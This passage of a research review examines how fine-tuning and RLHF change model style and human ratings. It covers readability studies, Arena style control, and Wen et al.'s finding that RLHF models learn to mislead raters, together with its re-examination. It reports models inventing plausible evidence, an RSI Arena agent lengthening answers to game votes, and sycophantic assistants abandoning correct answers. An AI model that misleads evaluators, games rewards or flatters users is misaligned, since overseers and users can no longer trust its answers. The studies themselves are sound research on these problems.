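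The Llama result is also fragile, because the base model's 0.49 represents only four dashes in 8,186 words. The tuned model wrote none in 9,241. If both versions used dashes at the same rate and each dash were independent, all four would fall in the base model's essays about 5% of the time. The evidence is even weaker because dashes tend to cluster in particular essays. Llama's markdown features fell from 28 to 5 in the same test, so tuning does not always add formatting.

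Ten essays give only a rough estimate of a model's dash rate, even for models that use many dashes. In a second run with the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek V3's rate rose from 6.95 to 8.66, and GPT-5.4's fell from 1.43 to 0.75.

### When no significant difference was found

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that tuning does not cause the familiar AI style. Mahapatra had each model write 1,000 texts from 15 prompts that asked for analysis or discussion of topics such as remote work and climate change. The study counted 24 features, including bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each feature's rate by its rate in a large reference collection. The table shows the average of these ratios, so a value of 8 means the features were on average eight times as common as in the collection. The p-value is the probability of a difference at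 least this large if tuning had no effect.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, but no change was statistically significant. Mahapatra takes this as evidence that tuning has no effect, but high p-values mean only that chance could explain the differences. A large effect can also produce high p-values when the data are few or vary widely, as these ratios do. A confidence interval would have shown which effect sizes remained possible.

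The average increase of 373% also does not show that tuning has a large effect. Without OLMo, it falls to 99%. OLMo's own average of 104.60 comes mostly from markdown headings, which were about 2,097 times as common in the tuned model's texts as in its reference collection. Averaged over 24 features, that ratio contributes about 87 of the 104.60. It is so high because headings were almost absent from OLMo's reference collection. They were about 800 times as common in the collection used for the other models, and the ratio would have been about 2.6 if OLMo had been compared with that collection.

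Headings still became at least 21 times as common after tuning, since the base OLMo model's highest ratio for any feature was 99. A fairer summary would show each feature separately and average the logarithms of the changes, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. Across the four pairs, the logarithmic average gives a typical increase of 2.9 times, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary average.

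Four pairs are too few to answer the question for models in general, even if they were summarized better. If increases and decreases were equally likely, all four pairs would change in the same direction one time in eight. In addition, the Mistral pair is mismatched, because its base model is version 0.3 and its tuned model is version 0.2.

### Longer answers and how much they convey

Tuned models generally write longer answers, and longer texts repeat more words. A tuned model can therefore appear to have a less varied vocabulary on a simple measure, such as the number of different words divided by the total, just because it wrote more. Comparing passages of equal length avoids this.

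Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, tested whether the extra length is padding. For each prompt, they drew 100 answers, measured the model's average uncertainty about the next token in each answer, and correlated this average with answer length. A negative correlation means that longer answers are more predictable per token, as they would be if the model started repeating itself. Each cell shows the correlation before and after tuning.

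| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.02 → 0.09 | −0.27 → 0.38 | −0.13 → 0.23 |
| Coding | −0.41 → 0.61 | −0.38 → 0.26 | −0.27 → 0.40 |
| Sentence completion | 0.06 → 0.52 | −0.26 → −0.29 | −0.23 → 0.15 |
| Story writing | −0.27 → 0.16 | −0.24 → −0.13 | −0.17 → −0.02 |

The correlation rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Tuned models were more predictable overall, but their longer answers were less likely to become repetitive. Most of the increases remained when the prompts included five worked examples, so the base models' unfamiliarity with the tasks does not fully explain them.

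Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuned models convey information more efficiently. This is true if information means unpredictability, but random words would also score high on that measure. The study did not check whether the answers were true or whether people learned more from them. It is good evidence that the extra length is not just repetition, but much weaker evidence that tuned models explain things better.

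### Whether AI text is harder to read

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for features that, according to earlier psychology research, slow readers down. These include stacks of three or more nouns, unusual word pairs, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and long distances between grammatically related words. They also counted human actions attributed to things, as when a conversation "is eating its own tail".

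Researchers collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used unusual word pairs and attributed human actions to things more often than people did. In chat, most of the nine also stacked nouns more often and placed grammatically linked words farther apart. The human text used as the comparison for chat came from film and television subtitles, which are scripted and often brief, so part of the difference in chat may be due to genre.

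To compare different wordings of the same content, the researchers translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back. The difficult features mostly became rarer, which suggests that the models could have expressed the same content more simply. But machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common phrases no matter who wrote the original, so the differences between models are more informative than the overall decrease. Text from both versions of Llama changed little. In the Olmo 3 family, the effects were smallest for the base model, larger for the Instruct version and largest for the Think version, which matched frontier models.

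The researchers suspect that training for mathematics and coding rewards brevity over clarity. To test this, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. Without a KL penalty, the model almost always dropped the optional word "that", even in constructions it had not been trained on. However, it picked up only one of four unrelated kinds of shortening. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make grammar denser, but not that this happened in any commercial model. Newer models can also improve. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and the difference was clear in eight of them.

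In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in news. They told GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 496 articles and keep all the facts, then used a separate model trained on recordings of people's eye movements to predict how long each version would take to read.

| | Human article | AI rewrite | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
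| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |

The rewrites used longer and rarer words but fewer of them, so the predicted total time fell slightly. The difference of 3.5 milliseconds per word is small compared with the prediction model's typical error of 15 to 16 milliseconds per word on human-written passages. Random errors largely cancel out over 496 pairs of articles, but a consistent error on AI text would not. Such an error is possible because the prediction model was trained only on human-written text.

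Clark and colleagues found more unusual word pairs in AI text, while Cekini and colleagues found that its words were easier to predict. Both can be true, because an unusual pair of words may still be easy to predict from the paragraph before it. The studies also used different tasks, and Clark and colleagues found weaker effects in single essays than in long chats and coding sessions. Neither study measured how well people understood the texts. To do that, researchers would need to give readers base-model, tuned-model and human versions of the same content, time their reading and test their comprehension.

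## Collecting human ratings without mistaking style for correctness

Human preferences guide RLHF and determine many of the leaderboards that rank the resulting models, but they do not measure correctness. People often favour longer, better formatted or more confident answers, and they miss errors they lack the time or knowledge to check. To find out whether fine-tuning made a model more accurate or only more appealing, experimenters can have raters judge answers whose correctness is known. When that is impossible, they can adjust preference votes for style, though this may also hide some real differences in quality.

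### Asking about preference and asking about correctness

A rater's preference between two answers can't be wrong, but a judgment about whether an answer is correct can be. If voters choose one model's answers 60% of the time, that measures their preference, even if every answer they chose contains an error. Finding mistakes in correctness judgments requires comparing them with known right answers, such as the results of a program's full set of tests or labels from people who checked the material without a time limit.

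Suppose raters judge 100 answers from a model before RLHF and 100 after it, and half of the answers are correct each time.

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that raters accept | 40 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 20 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 66% |

Approval rises by 15 points although accuracy has not changed, and 13 of the 15 additional approvals go to wrong answers. Without the answer key, the rise would look like a gain in accuracy. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, shows the problem directly. Raters who became more lenient in general would also accept more wrong answers, so experimenters should also report the share of correct answers accepted. Here that share rises only from 80% to 84%, so the raters have become worse at telling right answers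 from wrong ones.

It also helps to show raters one answer at a time. Raters asked which of two answers is correct may choose by style when both are right or both are wrong.

### Planted errors and assertive wording

Two 2023 experiments, on models that are now old, showed how easily raters overlook errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them by hand to give each the intended flaws. One answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Raters chose the better of two versions or declared a tie. Crowd workers judged 5,280 pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees judged a sample of 200.

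The table uses the Elo rating system from chess. Every version starts at 1,000, and a 400-point lead means expected odds of winning of ten to one. The short answers have about 50 words, and the others have about 100.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Raters with master's degrees | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 |
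| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1,015 | 1,108 | 771 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 | 861 |

Crowd workers rated answers with several major errors slightly above correct answers that were short or ungrammatical. The answers with major errors led the short correct ones by 55 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 58%. The raters with master's degrees scored answers with major errors well below both kinds of correct answer, but they scored answers with several minor errors about the same as short correct ones.

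The crowd workers' ratings are all close to 1,000, as they would be if many workers had guessed or declared ties. So the result is better evidence that the workers failed to penalise errors than that they liked errors.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated short correct answers at 1,158 and longer answers with several minor errors at 993, which corrected their order in the table. Crowd workers did not improve in the same way. For accuracy, they rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with several major errors at 955. Asking specifically about accuracy helps only if the judge can check the facts and does so.

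Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how an answer's faults affect its overall rating. One group of crowd workers scored 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. Another group marked which of ten faults, if any, each answer had. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Factual errors may affect the score more than this result suggests, because workers agreed less about them than about refusals, and noisy labels make a fault look less important than it is.

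Workers' general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. They marked more factual errors when the researchers paired an answer with a different question, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure of the topic. They checked 300 answers for each type of fault themselves, to estimate the true error rates. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. The contrast was clearest for answers that sounded unsure, where crowd workers marked more factual errors than in ordinary answers but the researchers found fewer, apparently because these answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

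Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that assertive wording raises scores, or that people hear good answers as more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which went through RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. But those models differed from it in many other ways, and the comparison included no base version, so this is only a hint that RLHF increases assertiveness. (Reward models trained on human ratings can have biases of their own, which the next section covers.)

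### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Many open-ended requests have no answer key. Experimenters can still adjust preference votes for measurable differences in style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB + γ·z)

P(A beats B) is the probability that a voter prefers model A's answer to model B's. θA and θB (theta) are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ (gamma) is the effect of that difference on the vote. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If there are several style features, each has its own γ and z, and the statistical model adds up their products.

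Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and A's answers are always one unit longer. The log-odds of A winning are ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. If the extra length contributes 0.30 of this, the remaining 0.105 is the difference in strength. The predicted win rate for answers of equal length is then σ(0.105), or about 53%.

These votes alone can't show that style contributes 0.30, because A's answers are always longer by the same amount. The votes fit equally well if style contributes nothing and A is stronger by 0.405. Estimating γ requires comparisons in which the difference in style varies. If A won 60% of the votes when its answer was one unit longer and 53% when the two were equally long, the difference in log-odds would give a γ of about 0.30.

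An experimenter would need about 700 votes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Most pairs of models on a leaderboard have far fewer votes, so γ has to be estimated from comparisons among many models. Pooling these comparisons assumes that voters respond to style the same way whichever models they compare.

### Style and sentiment control on Arena

Arena, the voting site on which Llama 3 did so well, added these terms to its rankings in 2024 under the name "style control". Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjusted for the length of each answer in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They measured length by the relative difference:

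(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

When the difference in length between two answers is divided by their combined length, a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between short answers. The result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens.

Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

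Arena later introduced "sentiment control", which also adjusts for emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each reply's tone into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive replies won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, possibly because some users had asked the model to make fun of them.

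Those win rates do not account for which model wrote the reply. If stronger models are also more cheerful, part of the apparent advantage of cheerfulness comes from their strength. The adjusted ranking avoids this error by including a term for each model's strength.

### A French arena with 137,000 votes

*What Wins a Vote* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examines a larger set of style features, using about 137,000 votes on 116 models. The votes come from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government, and the analysis uses only the text each person could see when they voted.

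Bold text was more strongly linked to winning than any other formatting feature. An answer that used one standard deviation more bold than the competing answer had 20.4% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for the other formatting features and the models' strengths. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced this to 11.0%. In an otherwise even match, these figures correspond to win rates of 54.6% and 52.6%. Nearly half of the original link therefore came from other features that tend to accompany bold text, such as greater length.

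The researchers also measured how varied the vocabulary was, using moving windows of 50 words to limit the effect of length. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised the odds of winning by 16.8%, compared with 8.3% for length.

When Zilinskas and colleagues left out the terms for the models' strengths, the figure for bold text rose from 11.0% to 29.1%, because models that voters like also tend to use more bold.

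Bold text appeared to influence people's votes less in longer conversations. It raised a response's odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one message and by 3.1% when they voted after several. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different tasks or standards, so conversation length may not have caused the difference.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. It predicted individual votes only slightly better than formatting alone, with 64.2% correct instead of 63.5%. Small effects on single votes can still reorder a leaderboard when many models have similar ratings.

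### Ten assistants from one base model

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied Arena's method to models with the same starting point. Ten AI agents each spent up to six days turning one NVIDIA base model into an assistant. People then voted between anonymous answers from these assistants and from NVIDIA Instruct, the company's own post-trained version.

The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Without style control, NVIDIA Instruct had a rating of 1,182 and the best of the other assistants, trained by GPT-6 Astra, had 1,161. With style control, their ratings were 1,094 and 1,095.

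In a second round, the agents received the votes on their own models and had three more days to improve them. The researchers estimated the effects of style separately for each round. The table compares these estimates with the ones Arena published in 2024. Each estimate is the change in log-odds for a difference of one standard deviation.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
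|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The estimated style effects for RSI Arena changed greatly between rounds. In the first, bold text had a clear effect and length might have had none, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.036 to 0.370. In the second, length had the largest effect and bold text had essentially none. The estimates use only 795 and 1,096 votes, and long answers often contain lists and bold text, so the model can't reliably separate the effects of these features. An adjusted rating is more trustworthy than the γ for any single feature because it depends mainly on the features' combined effect.

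Using votes to guide further training can also push models towards style. One agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and tried to make its model's answers longer. Another chose prompts and checkpoints with a reward model that agreed with the votes about as well as answer length did. The votes still contained useful complaints about incomplete answers, repetition and unnecessary refusals. Eight of the ten assistants moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct in the adjusted ratings, including one that gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

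### When length and layout are merits

Style control can penalise a model for a better answer when the improvement also changes the answer's style. A longer answer may be more complete, and headings can make it easier to use. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. In such cases, γ includes part of the value of the better content, and the adjustment removes that part from the model's score.

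Several results support this objection. In the 2023 experiment on assertiveness, models were also asked to use complex language, and more complex answers were less likely to contain factual errors. Adjusting for complexity there would have removed a real sign of accuracy. In RSI Arena, the lowest-rated assistant in the first round, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave answers with a median length of only 61 tokens, and some were probably too short to be useful. Its second version had a median of 508 tokens, and its adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA Instruct to 35 below, though its benchmark results barely improved. The higher rating could reflect more complete answers or a length advantage that the adjustment failed to remove.

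Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjustment brings a ranking closer to results on capability benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that a benchmark and the votes rank the models identically.

| Benchmark | Models | Original ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
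| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on these four benchmarks and on the three others tested. Every difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the results do not show that the original ranking is better, but they also do not support the idea that an adjusted ranking measures capability more accurately. The comparison also leaves out several of the models whose ranks changed most on the live leaderboard.

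An adjusted rating can hide a preference that voters clearly have. In a follow-up to the second round of RSI Arena, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of 65 direct comparisons with the assistant that GPT-6 Astra had trained, and lost 18. With style control, the two had almost equal ratings in that round, 1,054 and 1,061. The follow-up included some comparisons with web search, which the ratings exclude. The direct result is important when choosing an assistant for these users. The adjusted ratings help explain why they preferred NVIDIA Instruct, since the near tie means that length and formatting may account for most of the preference.

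Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment that randomly adds or removes formatting while keeping the content the same, so that any difference in votes would come from the formatting. Length is harder to test this way because adding words usually adds information or claims. Until such experiments exist, the researchers advise publishing the original and adjusted rankings side by side.

### Whether RLHF makes errors more convincing

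Even a perfect adjustment for style could not show whether people recognise wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; ICLR 2025) by giving raters answers whose correctness the researchers knew. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The answer key came from several people who had answered without a time limit. In the programming task, a solution counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem, and each problem had an average of 34 tests.

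Both models had about 7 billion parameters and went through SFT before RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers ran RLHF twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a general reward model trained on Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any solution that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

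Thirty-five raters had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task. Raters did not know which model had produced an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
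|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' overall error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely changed. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the change.

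Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the increase in raters' errors. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the case, made more errors after RLHF, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. Raters had not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both models and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it. When the researchers trained models with a reward for true correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

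The raters' comments suggest why they missed the errors. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the model's evidence was more plausible after RLHF and its arguments were more consistent. Wrong programs written after RLHF had fewer functions and more complex logic, which made them harder to read. Some passed every test a rater wrote but failed others in the full set.

The reading task was very hard to judge. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes, and even before RLHF the raters' error rates were not far below the 50% expected from guessing. The result therefore applies best when people approve answers they can't properly check. The programming raters did better at first, but there were only ten of them, and their increase in errors was barely significant (p = 0.049).

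### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the reading task. They were trying to build on the experiment when they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

One cause was that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during RLHF. GPT-4o judged that the shortened text lacked the information needed to answer in about 87% of cases. The other cause was that the reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. In most cases, the model being trained could not learn which answer was correct, but it could still learn to argue more persuasively.

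The re-examination repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the full passage to both models. This required replacing Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can handle longer texts. The researchers also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

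Some of that gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the right format. According to an appendix, accuracy rose from 36% to 70% during training, and 36% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Still, guessing in the correct format could not produce 72% accuracy.

To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened passages and to a reward model that was not given the passage. Accuracy then stayed near 50%, so the gain depended on the full passage. But accuracy also no longer fell as the reward rose, which was how the researchers defined the original failure. The new model or the new instructions must have prevented that fall, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation, although the researchers blame it entirely in their summary. Flat accuracy with a rising reward is also still compatible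 with the original claim that RLHF raises approval without raising accuracy.

The re-examination did not repeat the human study, so it offers no new false positive rates. It also did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward model, although that reward model lacked the same information. For programming, the researchers checked only the data and code. They found that the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programming. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment shows about ordinary RLHF.

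The original authors replied in an earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They said that popular training software commonly shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long source. They had neither prompted the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception, and they stood by calling the effect unintended.

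This is a reasonable defence of studying weak supervision, but it does not make the setup typical. The judges in one of the earlier studies they cite also lacked the full text, but they had a tool that verified quotations, so a model could not simply invent evidence. The original paper called its method a standard form of RLHF and did not mention the shortened passages or the missing text.

The human ratings are still valid measurements of the models the raters saw, and those models produced more convincing errors after RLHF. But the reading results are weak evidence about models that can see the text they are asked about. The programming result is less affected by the flaws and is now the better evidence, despite its small group of raters. Repeating the human study with the corrected reading models would show whether their remaining errors have become harder to spot.

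## Tracing a change in style or tone to the training that caused it

When a tuned model's style differs from its base model's, the cause could be the example answers, the raters' preferences, a flaw in the reward model or an instruction added after training. Researchers can narrow down the cause by scoring answers that differ in one feature, repeating the raters' task with new participants, or training a model on a single trait. Developers can also search their own training records.

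### How much of the reward is for length

An early study of this kind, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), looked at why RLHF makes answers longer. It trained Llama 7B on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote one good reply and one deliberately worse one.

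The researchers grouped answers from before and after RLHF by length, with each group covering a range of 20 tokens. If the average reward rises within a group, the answers have improved at roughly the same length. The rest of the gain in reward comes from a shift towards longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
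| Share of the reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain came from anything other than length. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after RLHF had similar lengths, but the share was still only 15% in a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer.

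For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting models won about as often as those trained with a learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but such a bias can't fully explain these wins. On WebGPT questions, the model trained on the length formula won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight SFT answers won 48% with an average of 141 tokens. Rewarding length evidently changed something else too, perhaps how much detail the answers gave.

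The preference data favoured length only mildly. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

Balancing the training pairs by length removed this correlation on Stack. RLHF then produced answers that averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and beat the standard RLHF answers in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD the correlation barely fell, and on WebGPT the balanced reward model predicted preferences little better than chance. The length imbalance was clearly a cause on Stack, but it explains the other two cases less well.

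### Rewriting an answer to change one feature

Answers sorted by length still differ in other ways. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by creating matched pairs. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (here, flattery and excessive agreement with the user). Because any rewriting can introduce other changes, the model then rewrote the exaggerated version back to a plain one, and the researchers compared the two rewrites.

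Four reward models trained on the same public dataset scored the pairs. Three general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, also judged them, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only 12.6% for lists. The reward models chose the version with a list almost 90% of the time, but people usually did too, so a strong preference in a reward model is not necessarily an error.

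For sycophancy, people chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but the general-purpose models chose it 75% to 85% of the time. This difference matters to developers who use such models in place of human raters.

Even so, the reward models' choices differed from people's on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. Two judges can each choose the flattering version half the time but in different pairs. Some of the measured disagreement is also noise, because each pair received only three votes. The formula also counts a pair that people declared a tie as a vote for the plain version.

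To find the source of these biases, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. These results are consistent with training having magnified small imbalances in the data, but correlation alone can't establish that it did.

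The proposed fix gives better evidence because it changes the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the edited pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favoured either of these features more than people did, so training against them overcorrected.

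If the rewriting changed only the feature, then the feature caused the difference in score within a matched pair. This doesn't show that an assistant trained on those scores will acquire the feature, and this study trained no assistants. The size of the difference also matters, but counting how often one version wins ignores it. Under the formula for the ideal result of RLHF with β = 0.1, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by 1.1, while a difference of 0.5 multiplies them by 148.

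### Re-creating the raters' task

A reward model's bias may come from the raters. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters' preferences could explain the words that tuned models overuse. They had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and compared the vocabulary. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The increase for "nuanced" is more than 80-fold, but 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the base model's entire output. "Radar" was also among the overused words, apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model stayed on that topic.

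For the rating task, the Instruct model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. The researchers discarded versions with well-known AI words such as "delve", in case participants recognised them. They selected 30 pairs of versions of similar length, one with many of the words on their list and one with few. Because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, the researchers recruited 400 participants there, mostly in Africa. They excluded almost half for failing attention checks, reading too fast or completing too few items. The remaining participants made 4,039 choices and preferred the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

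Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats all the choices as independent, even though each participant judged many pairs and the same 30 pairs were reused. Their second analysis accounts for this repetition and implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Its result also appears highly significant, but only because it compares the 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%, the rate expected by chance. The preference is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 13% of the time.

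The explanation also fits badly for "nuanced", the word that increased most. Participants chose the word-rich version in only 46.6% of judgements when it contained this word, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. They may have recognised the word as typical of AI, although the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data.

A slight preference can still have a visible effect after training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.10. With β = 0.1, the ideal result of RLHF would multiply the odds of the word-rich version by 2.6. That is far less than the 29-fold rise in "underscore", which would need a β of about 0.03. SFT may account for much of the rest, since it trains the model to copy the vocabulary of its examples, but Juzek and Ward set it aside because no earlier work had linked it to overused words.

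Re-creating the task can show what people like the original raters prefer under similar conditions, but not what Meta's own raters preferred or how much of that preference the model learned. Zhang and colleagues' work on typicality bias gives more direct evidence of raters' preferences because it used an existing set of human ratings.

### Looking for sycophancy in preference data

Sycophancy is the most studied change in tone that researchers attribute to raters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in four situations:

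- The assistants gave a poem, argument or solution more positive feedback if users said they liked it or had written it.
- They often gave up correct answers when users replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They agreed with wrong answers that users suggested tentatively, which reduced accuracy by up to 27%.
- They analysed a famous poem under the wrong poet's name if the user had misattributed it, although they could identify the real author when asked.

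To find out whether people reward such behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others stayed the same. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

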